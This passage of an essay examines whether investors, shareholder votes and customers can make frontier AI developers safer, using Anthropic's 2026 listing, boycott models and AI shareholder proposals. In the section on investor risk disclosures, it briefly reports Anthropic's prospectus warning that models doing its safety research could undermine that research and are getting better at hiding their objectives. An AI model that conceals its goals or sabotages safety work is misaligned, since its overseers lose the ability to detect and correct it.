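Anthropic received none of the money from trades at these later prices. Someone who bought at the opening paid $28.50 more per share than Anthropic had received, and the difference went to the seller. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic appeared to have sold the shares for about $15.6 billion too little. By the following Tuesday the shares were below $83, and the offering price no longer looked low.

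News reports gave several reasons for the fall. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and worries about Nvidia, whose chief executive had just been forced out. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* adds competition from cheaper models and share sales by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who it says each sold more than 3.37 million shares a day after the listing. But each of those sales equals a seventh of the 23.6 million shares that the seven founders had already agreed to sell in the offering, so the filing almost certainly recorded that sale rather than a new one.

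The recovery had similar explanations, none of which involved safety. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) mentions the shares' upcoming entry into the index. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) attributes the record close on 4 December to a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues, after a report that OpenAI had missed its target.

### How many investors have to stay away

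*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models what happens when some investors refuse to hold polluting companies. Investors in the model dislike risk, so they pay less for a share than they expect it to be worth. This discount is smaller when the risk is spread among more investors. When green investors refuse to own a polluter, the other investors have to hold more of it, which they will do only at a lower price. The polluter can win the green investors back by paying to clean up.

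A simplified version shows where the threshold comes from. Let *D* be the discount on a share when everyone is willing to own it, and let *g* be the fraction of investors who abstain. The rest have to carry all the risk, so the discount grows to *D*/(1 − *g*), and the price falls by *Dg*/(1 − *g*). If cleaning up costs *K* per share, the company does it only if

*Dg*/(1 − *g*) > *K*.

Take a discount of $10 and a clean-up cost of $2.50. If 10% of investors abstain, the price falls by $1.11 and the company goes on polluting. The fall reaches $2.50 when 20% abstain, and beyond that point cleaning up pays for itself. I chose these figures to match the paper's own result

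Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner estimate that more than 20% of investors would have to be green before any polluter reformed, and they put the real share at 10% at most.

Below the threshold, abstaining changes the share price slightly but doesn't change the company's behaviour. The model also assumes that a company knows exactly what it must do to win investors back. Green investors can ask for a cleaner factory, but investors who avoid a careless AI developer would have to agree on an equivalent demand, such as giving an outside body a veto over releases.

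### How far the cost of capital moves

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) shows that the effect of a boycott on the cost of capital depends mainly on three things: how much money takes part, how much of the market it avoids, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. For shares about as volatile as the market, a simplified version of the formula is

rise in cost of capital ≈ *M* × *w* × *g*/(1 − *g*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

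Here *M* is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, *w* is the boycotted fraction of the market, *g* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who take part in the boycott, and *ρ* is the correlation between the boycotted shares and the others. If *ρ* is 1, the boycotted shares are perfect substitutes for the rest, so other investors can buy them without taking on extra risk and the boycott has no effect.

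Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth avoid a group of careless AI developers that make up 5% of the market. With an *M* of 6% and a correlation of 0.7, the developers' cost of capital rises by

6% × 0.05 × 0.05/0.95 × (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.008%,

or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. AI shares are more volatile than most. If they were twice as volatile as the market, the effect would be four times as large, about 0.03 percentage points. For a company that had raised as much as Anthropic did in November, $117.6 billion, these figures mean that investors would require between $9 million and $38 million more a year. Anthropic earned $38 million in about ten hours in the first half of 2026.

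The same reasoning applies to people who buy extra shares in a careful developer. As soon as they push the price slightly too high, other investors sell to them.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the socially conscious investors of the time changed the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. To change it by a full percentage point, such investors would need to own more than 80% of all invested wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies whose status as socially responsible investments had changed, and could not detect any effect on their value or cost of capital.

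### Evidence of larger effects

*The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that US tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. Many pension funds avoid these companies, so the remaining owners may demand a higher return for holding them. But *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) found that the extra return disappears after allowing for how profitable the companies are and how much they invest.

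*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) poses a more general challenge. It estimates that moving $1 into the stock market raises the market's total value by about $5, because many large funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares and can't sell when prices rise. The investors in Berk and van Binsbergen's model are far more willing to trade. However, the $5 estimate is for money entering the whole market. Moving money from one company's shares to another's should have a smaller effect, since investors can replace one share with another more easily than shares with bonds.

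*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2023) used the cost of capital that managers reported to investors on conference calls. Green and polluting companies reported similar figures before 2016, but afterwards green companies reported figures about 1 percentage point lower. The difference matters even if the managers were wrong about the market, because they choose projects using the figure they believe. On $117.6 billion, a 1-point difference is worth about $1.2 billion a year, more than 30 times the higher of the two estimates above.

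A developer might therefore respond to a shift among investors that is too small to show up in its share price. But climate investing changed after years of publicity, with support from large institutions and carbon emissions as a common measure. Investors who care about AI safety have nothing similar yet, so the smaller estimates are probably a better guide to what they can achieve now.

### Which companies respond to cheaper money

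Even if investors do change the cost of capital, they may change it for the wrong companies. Hartzmark and Shue (2022), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' emissions changed when their financing became cheaper or more expensive. Green companies hardly improved when financing became cheaper, because they had little pollution left to cut, while polluting companies got worse when it became more expensive.

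For the same revenue, the average polluting company in the study emitted about 260 times as much as the average green one. A green company that emits 1 tonne can cut at most 1 tonne, while a polluter that emits 260 tonnes saves 2.6 by cutting just 1%. According to Hartzmark and Shue, the polluters respond as they do because companies short of money prefer projects that pay off quickly, which usually means running the old plant for longer.

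A developer short of money might likewise cut safety testing before it cuts spending on its next model, because the model brings in revenue and the testing mostly protects other people. Withholding funds from xAI or DeepSeek could then make them less careful. But developers can't run down an old plant in quite the same way, and training a frontier model is a huge long-term investment, so very expensive capital could also slow them down.

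Cheaper capital may not make Anthropic much safer either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $237.2 billion after the listing, before counting the banks' option. A company with that much money can already afford any safety test it wants to run. But Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, so it will probably need investors again, and they will have more influence then.

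### What investors knew about the danger

Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic risk in unusual detail. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. The prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this concern among its own staff. Its models increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company also expects that measuring how well its models are aligned may become harder, because they have become better at hiding their objectives.

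Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business through public backlash and new regulation. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously. A company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, so a careless developer would have good reason to include the same warnings. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public.

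Even fully informed investors can pay a share price that ignores most of the danger, because they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would wipe it out and do $10 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion a year, but shareholders' expected loss is only $1.5 billion. In a fully informed market, the share price would reflect only the shareholders' loss. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet against the shares.

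### Whether there was a discount or a premium for safety

Before the listing, some analysts expected Anthropic's public purpose to lower its share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that shareholders generally don't favor this structure because it gives the board more power. Warby Parker and Lemonade, among others, have the same status, but they are far too small to show how investors would treat that status at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

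PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the prospectus came out. It expected the details in the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room to fall than to rise. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) suggested governance and the supply of shares as possible reasons for the shares' weak first days. However, investors may have been objecting to the founders' voting control rather than to safety work.

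Before the sale, buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value moved mainly with news other than the warnings in its prospectus. The Paypers (2026) reports that the estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then fell again after a sharp drop in technology shares. The prospectus appeared in the same month as the briefing, so the effect of its warnings can't be separated from that of the financial figures.

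Comparing Anthropic's valuation with OpenAI's doesn't show whether investors reward safety either. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion on annualized revenue of $50 billion, or 25 times revenue. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff awards and similar claims, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which looks like a small discount to OpenAI. At $126 a share, the multiple is about 34, which looks like a large premium. Anthropic's safety record hardly changed in the two weeks between those prices, so neither multiple is much evidence of what investors think of that record.

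Economists usually look for this kind of effect with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then attribute the rest of its movement on a given day to the news:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, used this method to study the first time US companies had to publish their toxic emissions. Companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was released. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is some of the best evidence that investors' reactions can improve a company's conduct, though the publicity may have caused some of the cuts.

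There have been few comparable events in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when their models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, so neither had a daily share price to study. Alphabet was listed when its Bard chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement in February 2023, and its shares fell by almost 8% on a day when the wider market fell only slightly. But investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind in AI, which is almost the opposite of worrying that it was moving too fast.

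Anthropic's listing will make better studies possible, but not immediately. By 4 December its shares had traded on only 11 days, and on some of those days the price moved by around 10%. A 2% fall caused by a safety incident would be impossible to distinguish from these movements.

### What an ordinary saver can do

Anthropic is now joining the indexes that many savers' funds follow. MSCI was due to add the company to its global indexes at the end of November. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives 14 December as the date it joins the Russell 1000 and 21 December as the date it joins the Nasdaq-100. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever it contains. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that more than $800 billion follows the Nasdaq-100. J.P. Morgan estimates that funds will buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic's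 shares, about twice the figure in Inquisitr's headline, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*.

Dividing those purchases by $800 billion gives Anthropic a weight of roughly 0.75% to 1.6%. The other weights below come from Mint and predate the change.

| Company | Weight in the Nasdaq-100 | In a $10,000 fund | Link to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
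| Alphabet | 9.19% | $919 | Owns Google DeepMind and about 14% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 8.95% | $895 | Owns part of OpenAI and some of Anthropic |
| Amazon | 7.22% | $722 | Owns about 15% of Anthropic |
| SpaceX | 4.86% | $486 | Owns xAI |
| Meta | 4.14% | $414 | Builds its own models |
| Anthropic | About 0.75–1.6% | About $75–160 | Builds Claude |

A saver in this fund has at least three times as much money in xAI's owner as in Anthropic directly, though indirect stakes through Amazon and Google narrow the gap. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* gives the two companies' holdings shown in the table. Amazon's was worth about $250 billion at the price on 4 December. Amazon itself is worth roughly $2.8 trillion, judging by its weight in the index, so Anthropic accounts for about 9% of the value of an Amazon share. The rest is in shops, warehouses and cloud computing, which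 makes Amazon a poor choice for someone who only wants to back a careful AI developer. Microsoft is an even less precise choice, because it has money in two rival developers.

Savers who want to avoid particular developers can use direct indexing, a service that buys an index's shares individually and lets the customer leave some out. Leaving out SpaceX and Meta removes 9% of the Nasdaq-100. If those two beat the rest by 10 percentage points in a year, the saver's return is about 0.9 points below the index's. This is a modest cost for someone who doesn't want to profit from a developer they consider reckless. Excluding the shares will have almost no effect on the developer, since other investors will buy them.

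A fund with an ethical label won't necessarily make these choices for the saver. Many such funds rely on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records, and the raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. A company can also score well on carbon emissions and board independence without testing its models properly. Savers can learn more from a fund's holdings and exclusion rules than from its name. If the rules don't mention AI developers' conduct, the fund probably doesn't assess it.

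An AI fund's name can also mislead investors. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, Harbor Capital launched an Anthropic "ecosystem" fund. Its largest holdings, according to Asianet Newsable, are TeraWulf, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom and Riot Platforms. The fund selects companies for their business links to Anthropic and doesn't screen them for safety.

Savers have more influence when a developer sells new shares or bonds. OpenAI's expected listing would be one such sale, and Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic hopes to borrow in the debt markets at some point. If so many investors stay away that a developer struggles to fill an offering, it has to accept a lower price for its shares or pay more interest on its bonds. But if the offering attracts seven times as many orders as it needs, one saver's absence makes no difference, as in November.

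Anyone who buys a single developer's shares also takes a large financial risk for a very small effect on safety. A saver who put $10,000 into Anthropic at the opening on 19 November had about $7,000 three trading days later and $11,300 by 4 December.

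## Using votes and public pressure as an investor

One saver who refuses to buy a developer's shares has almost no effect on its cost of capital. Investors can also try to change what the developer does by talking to its managers, criticizing it in public, voting or suing. In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic in a public letter to postpone its stock market listing. The city's pension funds had only about $7 million in the company. Anthropic began talks with him within days, but it still went ahead with the listing five weeks later.

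### From private talks to lawsuits

Private talks are the mildest tool. Anyone can ask for a meeting, but managers decide whom to see, and they usually pick large shareholders. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied 2,152 approaches that one big investor made to US companies over social, environmental and governance issues. About 18% succeeded. Since February 2025, under guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor with more than 5% of a company can face much heavier disclosure duties if it threatens in these talks to vote against directors unless the company makes a particular change.

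A public letter puts more pressure on managers because customers, staff and journalists can read it. Anyone can write one without owning shares, but the company doesn't have to answer.

A shareholder proposal forces the company to put a request to a vote at its annual meeting. Under the SEC's rule, the proposer must have held $25,000 of the company's shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought $2,000 of Anthropic shares at the listing will qualify in November 2029. The vote is usually advisory, so directors can ignore a proposal that passes.

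Any holder of voting shares can vote against a director, which threatens that director's job. Investors can also nominate their own candidates if they campaign among holders of at least 67% of the votes. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the shares, because large funds voted with it.

Lawsuits have the most force because a court can give orders. Investors can sue over false statements that cost them money, or sue directors on the company's behalf. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) mentions current cases in Delaware over the founders' control of Meta and Cloudflare. But in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand before suing, which makes it harder to find out whether directors ignored a warning about a model. State prosecutors can sue without owning shares.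 Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

### Tighter rules for shareholder proposals

Companies that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In February 2025 the staff made it easier to leave out proposals about ordinary business or about social issues with little connection to the company. That November they stopped giving an opinion on most requests for the season that ran to September 2026. A company that claimed a reasonable basis could leave a proposal out, and a shareholder who disagreed had to go to court. The SEC had also put a rewrite of its shareholder proposal rule on its agenda, so anyone planning a proposal for 2027 will need to check the current version.

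The rules also depend on where a company is based. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies based there require shareholders to hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the company before they can submit a proposal. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company, so a small investor worried about Grok may be unable to get a proposal onto its ballot.

Investors still use shareholder proposals. The New York City Comptroller's office, together with New York State's comptroller and the investment firm Trillium, has filed one for Starbucks's 2027 meeting. It asks the board to restore a committee that oversaw labour relations. Trillium had earlier tried the same approach with AI at Alphabet.

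### How AI proposals have fared

The table shows some of the main AI proposals at the four largest US companies involved in frontier AI. All of the proposals failed. The support figures are approximate, but companies have to publish exact counts within four business days of a meeting.

| Meeting | Request | Total support | Support outside the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Give a board committee formal responsibility for AI | 7% | 14–17% |
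| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 18% | 37–43% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 17% | 43–51% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | 10% | 11–12% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% | 36% |

The last column assumes that the founders opposed every proposal. If *s* is a proposal's total support and *f* is the founders' share of the votes cast, then

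support outside the founders = *s* / (1 − *f*).

The proposal asking Meta for a report won 17% of the vote, but roughly half of the shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg may have supported it. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes. If he voted against the proposal and every other shareholder voted, support among the others was 17 / 40, or 43%. But many shareholders don't vote. If a quarter of the other votes went unused, the others cast 30 votes for every 60 of Zuckerberg's, which gave him two-thirds of the total. Support among the others was then 17 / 33.3, or 51%.

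Founders' votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. A company can refuse to put a similar proposal to another vote if the last attempt got less than 5% support, rising to 15% after two votes and 25% after three. Founders' votes count toward these totals. If Zuckerberg casts two-thirds of the votes at Meta and opposes a proposal, it needs 75% of the remaining votes to reach 25%. Meta could therefore keep a proposal off the ballot after the third year even if half of the outside shareholders had supported it every year.

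The votes explain little of what the companies did afterwards. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, eight months after the vote on misinformation. In February 2025, Alphabet dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Amazon published a safety framework that same month, but it had committed to do so at an international summit in Seoul in the same week as its 2024 shareholder meeting. Microsoft now reports every year on its responsible AI work, but it had promised to do so in 2023.

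None of the five proposals directly concerned catastrophic risk. The closest was the request for a board committee on AI, which got little support at either Alphabet or Amazon. Investors have an obvious financial reason to worry about copyright claims over training data, but less financial reason to ask who could stop a dangerous model. A future proposal on tests for dangerous capabilities might do better, but these results give little reason to expect it.

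### The attempt to delay Anthropic's listing

Levine wrote to Dario Amodei on 14 October, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that he wanted the company to address concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development before it listed. Amodei had recently called for the whole industry to slow down, and Levine replied that prudence should also apply to "the timing of an IPO".

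He also argued that waiting was in investors' interests. He warned in an interview that a catastrophic accident after the listing would be disastrous for the shares, so it was better to take a little more time first. Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026) reports that he considered the voluntary White House Accord inadequate.

Levine oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people, with about $330 billion in assets. Anthropic made up only about 0.002% of that, but the share was going to grow because the funds track the Russell 3000, an index that Anthropic was expected to join. His office told AFP that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors". This gave Levine a good reason to speak up, but it also weakened his position, because he couldn't credibly threaten to withhold money from a company whose shares the funds would soon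 have to buy.

Anthropic didn't immediately answer reporters' questions about the letter, but by 16 October it was talking to Levine. Neither side has published what they discussed. In early November Levine repeated his warning and emphasized shareholders' rights more.

That month, six state financial officers sent Anthropic a more specific letter. They asked who could halt a model, and they requested a time limit on the founders' control and estimates of the effects of 6-, 12- and 24-month delays.

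The first question was still fair after the prospectus came out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that it doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. Anthropic's safety framework does leave the decision to executives, but investors have to know to look beyond the prospectus to find this.

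On the second request, Anthropic had been moving in the opposite direction. Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no special share for the founders, which left the Long-Term Benefit Trust in control. A later draft added the founders' share, with no time limit. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes the company's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

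The third request was the most useful for judging safety, because a board that has never worked out what a delay would cost is less likely to order one. A rough estimate is easy to make. If investors require a 9% annual return, postponing all of a company's profits by *T* years cuts its value by

1 − 1/1.09^*T*.

| Delay | Loss of value | For a company worth $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2% | $63 billion |
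| 12 months | 8.3% | $124 billion |
| 24 months | 15.8% | $237 billion |

Holding back one model would postpone only some of the profits, so the loss could be much smaller, though it could be much larger if customers left for a rival in the meantime. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If the company believes that, a long delay is one of the largest financial risks it faces, and investors had good reason to ask for an estimate.

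Nothing public suggests that Anthropic conceded any of the three points before it listed on 19 November. The founders' control still has no fixed end date, and the company doesn't appear to have published the estimates or a reply to either letter. Al Bayan reports that the prospectus says Anthropic may slow or stop development if the risks exceed the available safeguards, but this doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic gave METR better access in October, but Amodei had promised that a month before Levine wrote.

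Even the banks that sold the shares had little influence over Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that the company told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the deal, and paid them nothing for selling the extra shares. The company had nearly seven orders for every share, so it didn't need any particular buyer, including one that asked it to wait.

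Levine's earlier experience with SpaceX was similar. Before the company's listing in June, the office of the New York City Comptroller joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, in asking it for one vote per share or a time limit on shares with extra votes. They also asked SpaceX to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive and to let shareholders take claims to court instead of arbitration. SpaceX went public with power still concentrated in Elon Musk's hands.

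### Why pressure worked better at OpenAI

A more successful campaign included a public letter to officials who could block a deal. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from moving control of its technology from a charity to a business. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* lists the economist Oliver Hart and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among their supporters.

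OpenAI completed its reorganization that October, but its non-profit foundation kept control of the business. OpenAI also agreed with California that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release even if it met the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly giving out grants.

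The former employees can't take all the credit, because Delaware's attorney general had promised to review the plan months earlier, unions and charities had sent their own petition, and Musk was suing. But the comparison with Anthropic is useful. The attorneys general had legal power over a charity's assets and could hold up a deal OpenAI wanted, whereas Levine and the state financial officers had no similar power. People who want to put pressure on a developer should therefore find out whose approval it needs, and write to them as well as to the company.

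### When voice beats exit

*Exit versus Voice*, which Hart also co-wrote, with Broccardo and Zingales, concludes that votes achieve more than boycotts if most shareholders care even slightly about other people. A short calculation shows how little concern a vote requires.

Suppose a developer could delay a model at a cost of *c*, which would spare the public harm worth *h*. A shareholder owns a fraction *θ* of the company and puts a weight *λ* on other people's gains and losses. If shareholders vote as though their own vote will decide the result, this one supports the delay when

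*λ*(*h* − (1 − *θ*)*c*) > *θc*.

The right side is the shareholder's own loss. The left side is the benefit to everyone else, after subtracting what the other shareholders lose.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could prevent $30 billion of expected harm through a delay that costs it $10 billion. A saver with $10,000 of shares would lose about $67, while other people would gain about $20 billion on net. The saver would vote for the delay if *λ*, the weight they give to other people's gains, is above roughly three billionths, so almost anyone who isn't completely selfish would support it.

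By the same calculation, even a founder with $20 billion of shares, who would lose about $133 million, would support the delay with a *λ* above 0.7%. In this example, a founder who refuses either cares extremely little about other people or disagrees about the facts. The founder might believe that rivals would carry on, so the delay would prevent only $5 billion of harm. The delay would then cost more than it saved, and no amount of concern for others would justify it. The model assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm, but people in AI disagree about it.

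It also assumes that a majority of ordinary shareholders can win a vote, which isn't true at several companies. If everyone except the founders voted for a delay, they would have about 40% of the votes at Meta and 49% at Alphabet. At Anthropic, Class A shares carry 49.9% of the votes, according to Financial Express, but the founders own roughly a tenth of those shares, so outsiders would have about 45%. Of the five companies, outside shareholders could outvote the founders only at Microsoft and Amazon, and even there most proposals are advisory.

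The model's case for voice over exit is therefore strongest at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. In a founder-controlled company, outside shareholders can't force a change, so their votes mainly inform the founders and the public. Voting can still be worthwhile, because a founder who learns that half of the outside shareholders want a safety report may decide that publishing it is easier than refusing every year.

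Individual investors cast only about 30% of their votes, and people who invest through funds usually leave voting to the fund manager. In the 2024 US proxy season Vanguard, one of the largest managers, supported none of the environmental and social proposals it voted on. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street now let customers in some funds choose between several voting policies. For someone with a pension in index funds, picking a policy that supports requests for risk reporting is free and probably the easiest way to influence companies.

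### What large investors ask for

Some big investors have published what they expect from companies that use or build AI. In August 2023, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, asked boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their systems are designed and tested, and manage the risks to people outside the company. It also called for governments to regulate AI. The British asset manager Legal & General has similar expectations. In 2024 both investors supported a proposal for Apple to disclose more about its use of AI. The proposal failed, with about 37% of the votes in favor.

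These policies cover every kind of company, so they include little about bioweapons tests or loss of control. An investor could adapt them for frontier developers by adding the questions that the six state officers asked Anthropic.

The Norwegian fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which gives other investors time to vote the same way. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, the fund supported a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, and opposed Satya Nadella's re-election as chair. Microsoft's management won both votes. The fund has less freedom to sell its shares. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because the government feared that the fund might have to drop the largest technology companies.

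US public investors face a similar limit. In *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) urged BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, to keep voting and talking to companies. They argued that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the US market's value, so many pension funds can't realistically avoid them. Other state officials had asked managers to be more passive, and a manager with customers on both sides may find it easiest to do little.

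The proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommends how investors should vote. Since 2025, its policy has allowed it to recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. Under this policy, directors could oversee reckless releases for years and face no opposition until an accident damaged the share price.

### What private investors could demand

Investors that negotiate directly with a developer can ask for more than ordinary shareholders can, because they can refuse to pay until they get it. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut this to $20 billion if the company didn't reorganize by the end of the year. SoftBank used the condition to make OpenAI more like an ordinary business. An investor could also withhold half of its money unless the developer gave an outside body the right to block a release.

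Microsoft's history with OpenAI shows that a right like this is useful only if the investor respects it. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft, which wanted the product as much as OpenAI did, tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. It confirmed this only after a former OpenAI employee told *The New York Times* about it in 2024.

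Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, mostly through non-voting shares. Their influence comes from the money and computing power that Anthropic needs. They could make new data centre capacity conditional on an outside test of each model, or ask for notice before Anthropic weakens its framework. But they also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so delaying a model would cost them money both as shareholders and as cloud providers.

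Google and Amazon also face a legal difficulty, because they build models that compete with Claude. If either one told Anthropic to hold back a release, competition authorities could suspect it of protecting its own sales. A condition applied by an independent evaluator would be easier to defend, because neither company would decide when the model came out. Pension funds that own shares in Alphabet or Amazon could ask those companies to include such a condition in their next investment, and at Amazon no founder has enough votes to block the request.

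## Whether rewards change what developers do

A contract clause, a shareholder vote or a $20 subscription makes AI safer only if a developer then acts differently. Anthropic describes one way this could happen, a "race to the top" in which a careful developer wins customers and good staff, rivals copy its practices to compete, and the whole industry becomes safer. When it replaced its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped the original would start such a race, and that rivals' copies of it might become industry standards or help shape laws.

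Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices, but they could have done so because of a new law, a promise to a government or pressure from their own staff rather than customers' spending. If governments caused the change, buyers may not be able to bring about further improvements by spending differently.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's.

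Customers probably had little to do with developers' adoption of safety frameworks. Few people outside the field had heard of these frameworks in 2023, and a subscriber couldn't have told from using ChatGPT whether OpenAI had one. Governments are a more likely cause. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a meeting in Paris the following February. Meta, Amazon and xAI each published a framework or a draft that month.

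Staff may also have helped this type of policy spread. People who test models for dangerous abilities often know one another and move between companies, and METR (then called ARC Evals) was promoting such policies when Anthropic adopted one. Anthropic's example still mattered because governments could point to a real document when they asked other companies for one. But most of the companies that followed had a government deadline to meet.

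Anthropic says some companies have also copied its filters against bioweapons. This is stronger evidence for a race to the top, because a company gives up more by installing filters, which use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, than by publishing a policy. Anthropic switched its filters on in May 2025, and OpenAI added similar safeguards to a new product that July. But OpenAI might have done so without Anthropic's example, because its own framework already required safeguards once its models reached a certain level of capability, and the two companies' models reached that level at about the same time.

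Exceptions can spread the same way safeguards do. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a catastrophe. GovAI points out that the October 2024 version widened this to cover less careful competitors in general. Six months later, OpenAI gave itself a similar option. OpenAI may have thought of it independently, but rivals who watch each other for good ideas will also notice which promises the others have dropped.

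Anthropic's current policy includes a promise that fits the race to the top. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, as long as the costs are comparable. GovAI would like other companies to promise the same. If they did, one developer's improvement would put pressure on the others to match it even if no customers noticed, though each company would still decide whether the costs were comparable.

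### Where safety-minded staff go

Developers compete hard for researchers, and researchers understand safety work better than customers do. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and TIME reported that he joined Anthropic later that month. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

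Safety may explain only part of this large difference. Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares were rising in value, so it would have attracted engineers anyway.

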